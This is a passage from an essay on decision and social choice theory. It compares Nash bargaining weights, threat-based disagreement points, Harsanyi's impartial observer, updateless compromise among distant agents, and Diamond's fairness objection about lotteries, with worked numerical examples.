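This outcome also maximizes a weighted sum, and we can work out the weights. Let *y* be any other outcome in the convex feasible set, and suppose the parties move a small fraction *t* of the way from *x* to *y*. Party *i*'s gain changes by *t*(*y*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ), which as a proportion of her gain is *t*(*y*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ)/(*x*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ). For small changes, the proportional change in a product is the sum of the proportional changes in its factors. Since *x* already has the largest product, that sum cannot be positive:

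(*y*₁ − *x*₁)/(*x*₁ − *d*₁) + … + (*y*ₙ − *x*ₙ)/(*x*ₙ − *d*ₙ) ≤ 0.

If we write *w*ᵢ for 1/(*x*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ), this means that *w*₁*y*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*y*ₙ is never larger than *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ. So *x* maximizes the weighted sum in which each party's weight is 1 divided by her gain.

With these weights, each party's weighted gain is 1. The Nash solution therefore satisfies Assumption B when utilities are scaled by these weights. The weights are always admissible because the outcome *x* gives every party more than her disagreement utility.

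The compromise that Treutlein calculates for Alice and Bob, in which each spends about 1.85 units on Bob's values, is the Nash solution. It leaves 8.15 of Alice's units and 3.15 of Bob's for her values, so she gains 1.31 and he gains 0.68. The weights are the reciprocals of these gains, about 0.76 and 1.47, a ratio of 1 to 1.92. Maximizing the weighted sum with a λ of 1.92 gives the same 1.85 units.

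| Rule | Bob's weight relative to Alice's | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compromise | – | 10 | 3.16 |
| Equal weights | 1 | 14 | 2 |
| Nash solution | 1.92 | 11.31 | 3.84 |
| Range normalization | 1.96 | 11.14 | 3.93 |
| Equal gains in the given units | 2.03 | 10.89 | 4.05 |
| Variance normalization | 2.5 | 8.75 | 5 |

Range normalization works well here only by luck, because it doesn't account for the disagreement point. In the game with player 1 and player 2, it gives equal weights, as variance normalization does, and player 1 loses.

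Under the Nash solution, a party doesn't gain more simply by being richer. If Alice had 1,000 units instead of 10, her gain would still be 1.31, because she would spend the same 1.85 units on Bob's values and receive the same 3.15 from him. But a goal does get a larger share when more parties have it. In one of Treutlein's examples, two of three agents have the same utility function, and the three can divide a surplus of 1 between that shared goal and the third agent's goal. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the gains, which gives the shared goal two thirds. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, a rival rule from 1975 that makes gains proportional to the most each party could have gained, gives it only half.

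Nash showed that his rule is the only one that satisfies four conditions. The outcome must be Pareto optimal, it must not depend on the scale of anyone's utility function, parties in symmetric positions must get the same, and removing outcomes other than the chosen one must not change the choice. Treutlein thinks that a rule this simple, with axioms this plausible, could serve as a Schelling point, an option that people settle on without communicating because it stands out. He also notes that literature searches find more than ten times as many papers on bargaining models for the Nash solution as for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, though he admits that Nash's fame and early start may explain this. The paper counts are weak evidence about what strangers elsewhere would find obvious. The axioms are better evidence, but only if the strangers also agree on the disagreement point, which the axioms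 take as given.

### Weights that change with the situation

The Nash weights change with what is feasible, as do the weights for an equal split in the circle example. If Bob has 8 units instead of 5, the admissible values of λ run from 2 to about 2.83, so he would refuse the old Nash weights. The new Nash value of λ is 2.43, which Alice would have refused when Bob had 5 units.

Parties who recalculate the Nash solution in every situation don't maximize any other fixed utility function of outcomes either. Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, shows this with an arbitrator who has to give an indivisible item to one of two people. The Nash solution is to toss a coin, so the arbitrator must strictly prefer the coin toss to giving the item to either person directly. But the vNM utility of a coin toss is the average of the utilities of its two results, and an average can't be higher than both.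 The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution has the same problem.

Ranking lotteries by the product of expected gains violates the independence axiom. Suppose the item is worth 1 to each person and both have 0 without it. An arbitrator who uses this ranking is indifferent between giving the item to the first person and giving it to the second, because the product is 0 either way. Now we mix each option with a 50 percent chance that the first person gets the item. The first option still gives the item to the first person for certain, so its product is 0. The second becomes a fair coin toss with a product of 0.25, so the arbitrator prefers it. Independence requires the arbitrator to stay indifferent. This axiom is unrelated to Nash's "independence of irrelevant alternatives", a condition about unavailable outcomes that his rule satisfies.

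Peitler keeps the vNM axioms and replaces the Nash solution with relative utilitarianism. This rule rescales each party's utility so that the disagreement point is 0 and the best she could get without making anyone worse off than at that point is 1. The parties then maximize the sum. For Alice and Bob, this gives a λ of 1.91, almost the same as under the Nash solution. Because the parties choose only among outcomes at which nobody loses, the rule always satisfies the participation constraint. But it does not guarantee that everyone gains, and the sum is the same whoever gets the indivisible item.

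Peitler's rule doesn't give a fixed utility function either, because it requires vNM preferences for each bargaining problem but lets them differ between problems. When Bob's resources rise from 5 to 8, for example, its λ rises from 1.91 to 2.41. This is fine for an arbitrator who settles one dispute at a time, but it isn't enough for agents who want one compromise function to guide many different choices.

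Treutlein avoids the issue by treating the compromise as a decision the parties make once and then stick to. They can find the weights from the Nash solution to their whole joint problem and then maximize the weighted sum, which satisfies independence. They could also look for weights that are admissible in every situation they expect. With a λ of 2.1, both Alice and Bob gain whether Bob has 5 units or 8, although neither outcome is the Nash solution. Such weights may not exist if the situations differ too much. The parties could then require only that everyone gains on average, but they would have to consent before knowing which situation they are in.

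### Acting alone and making threats

All of these rules except the normalizations and equal weights start from a disagreement point, and changing that point can change the weights greatly. The most natural choice is the outcome if each party acts alone and pursues only her own goals. In 1953, Nash proposed another, in which each party first chooses what she will do if there is no agreement, with the aim of improving the agreement she will get. Treutlein compares the two in a game where player 2 has an option that is useful only for hurting player 1.

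| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 is selfish | Player 2 punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | (4, 4) | (2, 5) | (−4, 2) |
| Player 1 is selfish | (5, 2) | (3, 3) | (−3, 2) |

If the two parties act alone, each acts selfishly and they get (3, 3). With that as the disagreement point, the Nash bargaining solution is (4, 4). Each party gains 1, so the weights are equal.

If threats count, player 2 threatens to punish player 1 if they don't reach an agreement. Player 1's best fallback is still to be selfish, so the disagreement point is (−3, 2). The Nash solution now gives player 1 a gain of 5.5 and player 2 a gain of 2.75, which makes their utilities 2.5 and 4.75. They can reach this if player 1 cooperates while player 2 cooperates a quarter of the time and is selfish otherwise. Player 2's weight is now twice player 1's. Although player 1 does much better than at the disagreement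 point, she gets less than the 3 she would have had if neither player had considered a compromise.

Carrying out the threat would also hurt player 2. If player 1 is selfish, player 2 gets only 2 by punishing her but 3 by being selfish too, so player 2 benefits from making the threat only because she expects player 1 to give in. Treutlein doubts that threats matter much to agents who never negotiate, since people often can't commit themselves to harmful acts and rational agents should arguably refuse to be coerced. But he also proves that the threat-based outcome is consistent with evidential reasoning, because under some beliefs about how the players' choices depend on each other, each player does best by playing her part in it. Ruling it out therefore requires something besides evidential decision theory.

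In the forum post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor argues against a similar rule called the CoCo value. Under this rule, each side's fallback maximizes the difference between its own payoff and the other side's. If one side gains an option that it doesn't care about but that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid, it can demand $500 for not using it. Everyone therefore has an incentive to invent worse ways of hurting everyone else, even if nobody ever uses them.

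Diffractor traces the trouble to the axiom that having more options should never leave a party worse off. Nash used much the same axiom to defend his threat point. The game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve, shows what is wrong with it. If one driver's car was built without a steering wheel, any sensible opponent will swerve. If she has a steering wheel, the opponent can demand that she swerve some of the time, so the extra option makes her worse off. We might make concessions to someone who can't help being dangerous, but not to someone who has chosen to be.

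If there is no agreement, Diffractor suggests a fallback in which each party does what is really best for her, given what the others do. In general there can be many such equilibria, and the post leaves open how to choose among them. Distant agents with separable utilities mostly avoid this problem, because what is best by each agent's own utility doesn't depend on what the others do. Some ambiguity remains when an agent has several options that are equally good for her but not for others.

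One commenter on the post objects that if the parties can choose any policy, they can also choose to carry out their threats, so it is not obvious why we should disregard those threats. The commenter also suspects that an equilibrium fallback would give agents a reason to change their preferences before bargaining, but doesn't consider this a strong argument. Another suggestion is to use whatever would really happen if bargaining broke down as the fallback. But when the parties reach an agreement, nobody finds out what would have happened without it.

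### What "no deal" means when nobody negotiates

Agents who never communicate have no negotiation that could fail. Each decides separately whether to follow the compromise. If one declines, the others don't learn of it and so don't retaliate. Some may go on cooperating, and some may prefer a deal within a smaller group. An agent who compares the compromise with universal selfishness is therefore assuming that everyone else will decline if she does.

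This assumption is reasonable if the agents' decisions are perfectly correlated, but the result changes if they are not. Suppose Alice considers the Nash compromise with Bob. If she follows it, she gives up 1.85 units of her own spending. If Bob follows it, she receives 3.15 units from him, whatever she does. On the evidential view, she should therefore take part only if doing so makes her at least 59 percentage points more confident that Bob does. By the same calculation, Bob's threshold is 65 points. If each of them expects a difference of only 50 points, both should decline, even though they would both gain if they both followed the compromise.

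Changing the weights helps only a little. A higher λ makes the compromise more attractive to Bob and less attractive to Alice. At a λ of about 1.95, each of them needs a difference of roughly 62 points, and at any other value one of them needs more. Below 62 points, no shared weights would satisfy both participation constraints, even though every λ between 1.58 and 2.24 is admissible when the alternative is universal selfishness. They could still find a mutually beneficial rule if each gave extra weight to their own utility, but they would lose some of the gains from trade.

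## Equal weights from behind a veil: the impartial observer and the updateless agent

So far, each party has judged the weights knowing what she wants and owns, so she has good reason to reject equal weights if they leave her worse off. Harsanyi argues for equal weights by asking what she would choose without this knowledge, if she were equally likely to turn out to be anyone in the group. Oesterheld thinks distant agents have a related reason to ignore some of what they know, since they can do better on average by acting as they would have decided to act before learning it.

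### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi (1953) sketched the argument economists call the impartial observer theorem in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking*, two years before the aggregation theorem. The sketch is only a few lines long, according to *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2018). *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics* (Mongin, 2001) gives the fullest reconstruction.

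The impartial observer will take the place of one of the *n* members of a group, with a probability of 1/*n* for each. To her, every outcome for the group is a lottery over identities. Outcome A from the earlier example gives her an even chance of being Ann with an apple or Bob with a coconut. She ranks these identity lotteries in line with the vNM axioms. She also follows what Harsanyi called the principle of acceptance, which means that when she imagines being Ann, she takes on Ann's tastes and ranks lotteries exactly as Ann does. The 1953 paper lacked this principle, which Harsanyi added in a footnote in 1955.

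The proof is short. Let *v*ⱼ(*x*) be the observer's vNM utility for being person *j* in outcome *x*. By acceptance, *v*ⱼ represents the same preferences as *j*'s own utility function *u*ⱼ, so *v*ⱼ = *a*ⱼ*u*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ for some positive *a*ⱼ. Since the observer is equally likely to be each person, her utility for *x* is, apart from a constant,

(1/*n*)(*a*₁*u*₁(*x*) + *a*₂*u*₂(*x*) + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ(*x*)).

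If we measure everyone's utility in the observer's units, each *a*ⱼ is 1 and she maximizes average utility. In a group of fixed size, this is the same as maximizing the total.

The equal chance explains the common factor of 1/*n*, but the units come from the observer's own comparisons. Suppose she finds it equally good to be Ann with an apple or Bob with a strawberry, and equally bad to be either of them with a coconut. If she assigns these outcomes values of 1 and 0, she values A and B at 0.5 each and D, in which both get pears, at 0.6, so she chooses D. A second observer agrees about the coconuts and the apple, but thinks that being Bob with a strawberry is only as good as an even chance of being Ann with an apple or with a coconut. She values A at 0.5, B at 0.25 and D at 0.45, so she chooses A. Both observers satisfy every premise so far.

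Mongin therefore adds a premise, uniform extended preference, that Harsanyi did not state as an axiom. It requires all observers to rank combinations of an outcome and an identity the same way. Without it, each observer arrives at her own weighted sum.

### Objections to the premises

Harsanyi described the observer as completely ignorant of her position, and treated this as equivalent to having an equal chance of each position. Mongin replies that ignorance doesn't imply equal probabilities. An equally ignorant observer might judge that she has a two-thirds chance of being Ann, and Ann would then count double. The philosopher John Rawls went further and didn't let his observer use probabilities at all. She must choose the outcome whose worst position is best, so she prefers a hundred people with a utility of 0.51 each to 99 people with 1 and one person with 0.5.

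We can avoid this dispute by stipulating the equal chance instead of deriving it from ignorance. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk do this because they regard the equal chance as an expression of impartiality, and they call Rawls's reason for banning probabilities spurious. Their stipulation is a fair reply to Rawls, but it also makes the theorem less impressive, as Mongin warns, because equal treatment is now one of the assumptions.

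Another objection is that the observer shouldn't treat identity lotteries like ordinary ones. If A is certain, she has an even chance of a favourite fruit because she may be Ann or Bob. If a coin decides between A and B, she has the same chance, but Ann and Bob each have an even chance too. In *Generalized utilitarianism and Harsanyi's impartial observer* (2010), Grant, Kajii and colleagues let the observer distinguish identity lotteries ("accidents of birth") from ordinary ones ("life chances"). She can then prefer the coin toss because it is fairer, and she can allow for people's different attitudes to risk. Her more general rule may transform each person's expected utility before averaging. Only an observer who must be indifferent between the two kinds of lottery has to use Harsanyi's plain average.

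The acceptance principle requires the observer to defer to tastes she may consider foolish, which is also a common complaint about Pareto conditions. In 1961 Jerome Rothenberg raised the stranger problem that if the observer takes on all of Ann's attitudes, it is no longer clear that the observer is the one making the judgement. Mongin thinks Harsanyi's later work avoids this problem. There the observer imagines being subject to the causes that gave Ann her preferences, and uses her knowledge of psychology to work out what she herself would then prefer, so she doesn't have to enter Ann's mind.

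The comparisons between people are harder to defend. Sen gave the example of a devout Muslim and a devout Hindu who might eat pork or beef. Acceptance requires the observer to judge that pork is worse than beef for the Muslim and beef is worse than pork for the Hindu. If she has to choose one dish for both, she also needs to know which violation is worse, and neither person's preferences settle that.

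Harsanyi believed that psychological laws would lead sufficiently informed observers to agree. Mongin answers with an altered version of a fable by La Fontaine, in which a banker would rather be poor and lighthearted, like the shoemaker, while the shoemaker would rather be rich and worried, like the banker. Both may understand both lives perfectly and still rank them in opposite ways, so more knowledge wouldn't remove the disagreement. A moral philosopher could perhaps accept this, but agents who have to arrive at the same weights without talking to each other can't. Even if all observers agreed, Sen's doubt about whether vNM utilities measure welfare would apply to this theorem too.

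### Equal weights without an observer

We can also get equal weights by adding an axiom to the aggregation theorem. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Suppose we have already built the weights into Ann's and Bob's utility functions, so that the group maximizes the plain sum. If Ann is at level *w* and Bob is at level *v*, swapping their levels must leave the sum unchanged:

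*u*Ann(*w*) + *u*Bob(*v*) = *u*Ann(*v*) + *u*Bob(*w*).

The gap between *v* and *w* is therefore the same on both scales, so the scales match apart from a constant. But the principle makes sense only if we can already tell when Ann and Bob are equally well off.

Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, need no such comparisons. Their anonymity axiom requires only that the group's ranking stay the same if people swap preferences. They combine it with the vNM axioms, strong Pareto and two conditions from the economist Kenneth Arrow's work on voting. One is that preferences about unavailable options must not affect how the group ranks the available ones. The other is that removing an option must not change how the group ranks the rest. No rule satisfies all of these axioms, so Peitler and Schlag relax one of Arrow's two conditions.

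A borrowed example shows why the first condition may be too strict. Four of five children get 1,001 toys under the first option and 1,000 under the second. The fifth child dies under the first option and recovers from a fatal illness under the second. If we look only at how the children rank these two options, we see that four prefer the first, but not how little the extra toy matters to them. To learn that, we have to ask about options in which they would die themselves.

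Peitler and Schlag relax either the first or the second condition by applying it only to options that each person finds exactly as good as some lottery over the remaining ones. If there are at least 2*n* + 4 possible options, the only rule that then satisfies the axioms is the sum of range-normalized utilities. Each person's utilities run from 0 to 1 over the options on offer if the second condition is relaxed, and over every possible option if the first is. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens had derived the latter version in 1999 from more technical axioms.

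Two people, Ann and Bob, illustrate the main step of the proof. Option A is best for Ann and worst for Bob, and option B is the reverse. Anonymity and the other axioms make the group indifferent between them. By Harsanyi's theorem, the group's utility for A is Ann's weight and its utility for B is Bob's weight, so the weights are equal. If the menu has no such pair, the relaxed conditions allow us to add one, because the new options don't extend anyone's scale.

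The new axioms don't resolve Oesterheld's objection that range normalization can leave a party worse off than it would be without a compromise. Treutlein has a related worry that anonymity in bargaining may require us to treat parties equally even when one contributes much more than another.

The rule also depends heavily on which options set the scale. Suppose Ann could in principle get a banana, and she finds an apple only as good as an even chance of a banana or a coconut. If the banana sets the top of her scale, her apple is worth 0.5 and her pear is worth 0.3. The group now values B at 1 and D at 0.9, so it chooses B instead of D, even if no banana is available. Peitler and Schlag recommend using the options on offer for bargaining and all possible options for public policy. Distant agents who want fixed weights would have to use all possible options, so they would need to agree on what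 those options are.

### The remote-controlled cake maker

An updateless agent follows the policy she would have chosen before learning her particular situation, even if she now knows that a different act would serve her better. Oesterheld thinks this strengthens the case for equal weights. Equal weights seem reasonable if we don't yet know our place in the universe or how many resources we will control, and an updateless agent decides from a similar perspective.

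He illustrates the idea with two agents who will share control of a distant machine that makes cake. Agent 1 values strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and agent 2 values vanilla twice as much as strawberry. On day one, they know only that the machine makes a single flavour. On day two, they learn which, and each presses one of two buttons. The first button sends some cake to the agent who presses it, and the second sends 20 percent more cake to the other agent. The agents can't communicate, but their thinking about such problems is perfectly correlated.

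Let the first button send one unit of cake, and let *s* and *v* be the amounts of strawberry and vanilla an agent receives. We can write agent 1's utility as 2*s* + *v* and agent 2's as *s* + 2*v*. Suppose they maximize the plain sum and the machine makes vanilla. Agent 1 can add 1 to the sum by serving herself, or 2.4 by sending 1.2 units to agent 2. Agent 2 can add 2 by serving himself, or 1.2 by sending cake to agent 1. All 2.2 units therefore go to agent 2, whose utility is 4.4. If the machine makes strawberry, everything goes to agent 1.

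| Rule | Agent 1, vanilla | Agent 1, strawberry | Average if both flavours are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each serves itself | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Each sends cake to the other | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Both maximize the plain sum | 0 | 4.4 | 2.2 |

The averages are the same for agent 2, so on day one both prefer the plain sum. On day two, they learn that the machine makes vanilla. Agent 1 now gets nothing from the plain sum, although she could have 1 by serving herself. The natural compromise is now to give her utility twice as much weight. A unit of vanilla then counts equally whoever gets it, so each sends cake to the other because of the 20 percent bonus. But agents who would switch weights after learning that the flavour is vanilla would also switch if it were strawberry, so on day one they can expect only 1.8 each. Both would rather bind themselves to the plain sum, and Oesterheld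 concludes that agents should commit to being updateless.

Going along with the plain sum on day two requires more than evidential decision theory. Agent 1 may be certain that agent 2 will follow whichever rule she follows, but the plain sum still gives her 0 and the exchange gives her 1.2. If she accepts the plain sum, it is for the sake of a strawberry machine that she knows doesn't exist.

The example is a better argument for fixing the weights early than for making them equal. Any fixed weights lead to the same choices if agent 1's weight is between 0.6 and about 1.67 times agent 2's. Equal weights are an obvious pick within this range only because the two agents are symmetric.

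### Forgetting circumstances and forgetting values

Harsanyi's observer would also choose the plain sum, but for a different reason. Even if she knows that the machine makes vanilla, she has an even chance of being agent 1, with utility 0, or agent 2, with 4.4. She therefore expects 2.2, compared with 1.8 if each agent sends cake to the other and 1.5 if each serves itself. These are the averages in the table, because agent 1's uncertainty about the flavour averages the utilities in the same way as the observer's uncertainty about her identity.

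The match disappears if one flavour is more likely than the other. Suppose that on day one both agents think there is an 80 percent chance of vanilla. The observer, who doesn't know whose tastes she will have, still gets the highest expected utility from the plain sum. But Agent 1 knows that she is the one who likes strawberry and that the machine probably won't make it.

| Rule, with an 80 percent chance of vanilla | Harsanyi's observer | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
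|---|---|---|---|
| Each serves itself | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Each sends cake to the other | 1.8 | 1.44 | 2.16 |
| Equal weights | 2.2 | 0.88 | 3.52 |
| Fixed weights of 2 for agent 1 and 1 for agent 2 | 1.88 | 1.84 | 1.92 |

In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein points out that even updateless agents have prior beliefs and will refuse a trade if those beliefs imply a loss. Agent 1 would lose from equal weights if the chance of vanilla were above about 71 percent. At 80 percent, both agents gain if they give agent 1 twice as much weight as agent 2 and keep these weights for both flavours. Updateless agents therefore still have to satisfy the participation constraint, only at an earlier time, and updatelessness leads to equal weights only if their prospects at that time are similar enough.

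An updateless agent has more in common with an observer that the economist William Vickrey described in 1945, eight years before Harsanyi's paper. Vickrey's observer doesn't know which income she will have, but she judges every position by her own tastes. Such observers can disagree if their tastes differ, and Vickrey got a utilitarian formula only by assuming that everyone has the same preferences. Mongin thinks Vickrey's version has no ethical grounding, because someone who keeps her own preferences isn't detached enough from herself to be impartial. In the cake example, Vickrey's observer would want as much cake as possible, whoever gets it, so she would have each agent send cake to the other. Agent 1, however, considers only what the machine might have made, and doesn't imagine being in agent 2's place.

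To reach Harsanyi's conclusion whatever the odds, agent 1 would have to be updateless about her own values, acting as she would have chosen to before knowing which flavour she likes. This may be reasonable if she wants the pleasure of eating cake, since she would enjoy vanilla if she had agent 2's tastes. It is much less natural for the art lover and the forest lover from earlier. The art lover wants there to be art, and the possibility that she might have loved forests doesn't make a universe full of forests any better by her values. She would need a further goal, such as having her values satisfied whatever they turn out to be. She would also have to decide how much forest is worth one unit of art. Harsanyi's observers could disagree about this same comparison, so choosing from before she knows her values doesn't remove the problem of scales.

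In its second post on Oesterheld's proposal, the Center on Long-Term Risk considers two brothers sharing a pizza, one of whom is hungrier and also likes pizza more. Before they knew which brother that would be, they could both have gained by agreeing to give him the larger share. The argument works well for hunger, because each brother can expect to be the hungrier one on some evenings. It is weaker for a lifelong taste for pizza, because the brothers may never have been able to agree without knowing who had it.

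Oesterheld doubts that the weights would shift much as agents learn more. An agent would need broad and reliable knowledge of the decisions that others face throughout the universe to revise her expected gains considerably. The cake agents are unusual because they learn the flavour of the only machine there is. If there were a thousand such machines, each equally likely to make either flavour, learning that one of them makes vanilla would lower agent 1's average from 2.2 to about 2.198. Oesterheld still thinks that information that did shift the weights could be harmful, and that it would be important to persuade agents to become updateless before they get it. For example, a civilization that discovered how to reprogram parts of the universe might be tempted to stop compromising.

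But an agent can know something about her own values without observing distant places. CLR argues that there is no true original position, because even people who have thought little about the matter have a rough idea of whether their values would gain from an updateless compromise. This knowledge also weakens the correlation the compromise relies on. If agent 2 committed to equal weights because he expected vanilla, he would be superrationalizing, since agent 1 has no such reason to commit.

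## Fair lotteries: Diamond's objection and ex ante versus ex post Pareto

Giving two people equal weight doesn't guarantee them equal chances. Suppose Ann and Bob both want the only ticket to a concert, and the ticket is worth 1 unit of utility to whoever gets it. A group that maximizes the sum of their utilities is indifferent between handing the ticket to Ann and tossing a coin for it, since the expected total is 1 either way. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is better because it gives Bob a fair chance.

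A judge took a similar view at the trial of Holmes, a seaman who helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a ship sank in 1841. The judge thought the victims should have been chosen by lottery, partly because a lottery guards against partiality and oppression (quoted in Epstein and Segal 1992, *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*). Someone who maximizes a weighted sum can accept this reason, since people with the power to choose may abuse it and make others worse off. But Diamond's objection applies even when nobody would abuse that power.

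### Two complaints and two axioms

Diamond's preference violates the independence axiom, but only for the group, as did the arbitrator's ranking of lotteries by the product of expected gains. If the group finds it equally good for Ann or Bob to get the ticket, independence requires it to find a coin toss between them equally good too. Ann and Bob can both satisfy the axiom, since Ann prefers getting the ticket for certain and Bob prefers the coin toss because it gives him a chance.

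The economist Roger Myerson gave an example in 1981 that supports the opposite complaint. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Ann and Bob both get tickets or neither does. Someone who cares about equality in the final outcome will prefer this lottery to a coin toss for a single ticket, because it never leaves one with a ticket and the other without. But each has a 50 percent chance of a ticket either way, so Pareto indifference requires the group to be indifferent, as with the fruit lotteries earlier.

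We can apply the Pareto conditions *ex ante*, to people's prospects, or *ex post*, to final outcomes, and the choice matters here. Ex post Pareto does not apply to Myerson's example, because no final outcome of one lottery is the same for both people as an outcome of the other. Mongin and Pivato's ex post criterion adds a principle for how society should choose under risk. If everyone agrees on the probabilities, a group can satisfy both the ex ante and ex post criteria by using a weighted sum.

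We can compare a plain sum with two rules that reflect the complaints. Epstein and Segal propose a family of rules for people who agree with Diamond. For two people with expected utilities *u*₁ and *u*₂, one version maximizes

λ(*u*₁² + *u*₂²) + 2*u*₁*u*₂,

where λ is at least 0 and less than 1. If λ were 1, this would be the square of the plain sum and would rank options in the same way. Lower values penalize differences between people's expected utilities. The table uses a λ of 0.5. The last column shows a simple rule for someone who cares about final equality, which subtracts half the gap between Ann and Bob from their total in each outcome and then takes the average.

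| Lottery | Heads (Ann, Bob) | Tails (Ann, Bob) | Plain sum | Equal chances | Equal outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both or neither | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Coin toss for one ticket | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Ticket to Ann | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The equal-chances rule gives up independence for the group but respects ex ante Pareto. The equal-outcomes rule satisfies the vNM axioms but violates ex ante Pareto, even when everyone strictly prefers the same lottery. Suppose the both-or-neither lottery gives Ann and Bob only a 30 percent chance of tickets. Its value under this rule is 0.6, higher than the coin toss's 0.5, so the group chooses it even though Ann and Bob both prefer the coin toss, which gives each of them a 50 percent chance. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk name several writers who accept a view like this, including Wlodek Rabinowicz and Matthew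 Adler, who keep Pareto for outcomes that are certain but reject it for prospects. Anyone who wants to rank the three lotteries strictly has to give up both independence and ex ante Pareto.

Epstein and Segal derive their family of rules by replacing independence with two other requirements. The first, which is weaker than independence, is that if the group is indifferent between two lotteries, it must also be indifferent between a toss that favours one of them by 2 to 1 and a toss that favours the other by 2 to 1, and likewise for any other odds. The second, which contradicts independence, is that if the group is indifferent between two lotteries, but some people prefer one and others prefer the other, the group must strictly prefer a fair coin toss between them. Together with strong Pareto and continuity, these requirements hold if and only if the group's ranking follows a quadratic function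 of expected utilities that rises with each of them and favours mixtures. The quadratic form fits both requirements because, as the odds of a toss between two equally good lotteries vary, the function traces a parabola with the same height at both ends. The parabola is therefore symmetric around even odds, and the preference for a fair toss puts its peak there.

### Can the group stop tossing coins?

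Harsanyi (1978), in *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics*, called the postulates behind expected utility theory "absolutely inescapable criteria of rationality for policy decisions". Diamond disputed this claim, so Harsanyi needed further arguments. In 1975 he had asked why a "bureaucratic lottery" should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". Suppose a rule gives tickets to green-eyed people, and Ann was born with green eyes and Bob with blue. If nobody could have predicted their eye colors, the rule already gave both of them a chance.

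A related objection is that a group that agrees with Diamond could never hand over the ticket. If Ann wins the toss, the group can give her the ticket or toss again. This looks like the choice it faced before the first toss, so it tosses again and never stops. It would even pay a small fee for each new toss.

Epstein and Segal reply that the choice isn't the same, because Bob has already had his chance. The objection relies on the assumption, which Peter Hammond called consequentialism, that a group must judge its remaining options without regard to what might have happened. Epstein and Segal propose that, after the toss, the group should prefer one option to another if and only if, before the toss, it preferred the whole plan containing that option. The group preferred one fair toss to any plan that favoured either person, so it now gives Ann the ticket.

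In one of their examples, two people share one indivisible unit of health, worth 10 to whoever gets it, and two units of money. One unit of money is worth 2 to a person, and both units together are worth 3. The group maximizes the product of the two expected utilities. Its best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, so each has an expected utility of 5 + 2 = 7, and the product is 49.

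Suppose person 1 wins the health. If the group carries out its plan, the utilities are 12 and 2, with a product of 24. If it gives both units of money to person 2 instead, they are 10 and 3, with a product of 30. A group that maximized the product again after the toss would therefore break its plan. But if it had intended all along to give the money to the loser, each person's expected utility before the toss would have been only 6.5. Epstein and Segal propose that the group switch after the toss to maximizing *u*₁*u*₂ + 12*u*₁ + 2*u*₂. This sum is 172 for the original plan and 156 for the alternative, so the group keeps to its plan. The weights 12 and 2 are the utilities that persons 2 and 1, respectively, would have got if the coin had landed the other way.

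This is a good answer to the charge of endless tossing, but the group now has to keep track of what would have happened to everyone and know when to start counting. Epstein and Segal accept that a natural lottery can be as good as an artificial one, but they don't say which past events give people unequal claims in the present. Eye colour may already have given Ann and Bob their fair chance if we start before birth, but they may still be owed one if we start today. We therefore can't use Diamond's view to decide whether to toss a coin until we settle on a starting point.

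Harsanyi's position has awkward consequences too. Suppose organ transplants are free and safe, and one person's kidneys fail. Epstein and Segal point out that a utilitarian would be indifferent between leaving things as they are and forcing a randomly chosen person to swap kidneys with the patient. On their view, the illness has already acted as a lottery, so the forced swap is worse. In practice, a utilitarian could object to such a policy because people would fear it, but indifference still seems wrong in the idealized case, where fear and medical risk don't count.

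### Unfairness as part of the outcome

In his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*, John Broome responds by describing the outcomes more fully. If Ann gets the ticket without a toss, Bob is treated unfairly, which is bad for him, so we can give him a utility of −0.2 instead of 0. The total is then 0.8 if the group simply hands Ann the ticket and 1 if it tosses a coin, so the toss ranks higher even by a plain sum. The group can also satisfy independence, because Ann winning fairly and Ann getting the ticket by decree are now different outcomes, and the group need not be indifferent between them.

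We can likewise treat inequality as a harm to the person who is worse off. If Bob minds having no ticket when Ann has one, he is no longer indifferent between the coin toss and the both-or-neither lottery, so ex ante Pareto doesn't require the group to be indifferent.

The problem with redescribing outcomes is that it can make almost any preference satisfy the axioms. Broome tries to prevent this by distinguishing two outcomes only when it is rational to prefer one to the other, so we need a theory of rational preference before we can apply the axioms. The vNM theory also asks for preferences over every lottery, including a fair coin toss between "Ann gets the ticket without a toss" and "Bob gets the ticket without a toss". It is hard to say what this lottery would be. Still, Broome's approach seems right when people mind unfairness. But if neither Ann nor Bob cares how the group chooses,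 we need an independent reason to think that the lack of a toss harms Bob.

### Similar sums from weaker premises

Rejecting independence isn't enough to escape Harsanyi's conclusion about the ticket. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, don't assume any of the completeness, continuity and independence axioms, for the group or for individuals. They do assume from the start that we can compare different people's prospects on one shared ranking, which Harsanyi's aggregation theorem doesn't require. They then add three axioms:

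- Anteriority: if each person faces the same probabilities in two lotteries, the lotteries are equally good.
- Reduction to Prospects: if everyone is certain to share the same fate, the group ranks lotteries as the shared ranking does.
- Two-Stage Anonymity: if a lottery has two stages, swapping people's places in one branch makes no difference.

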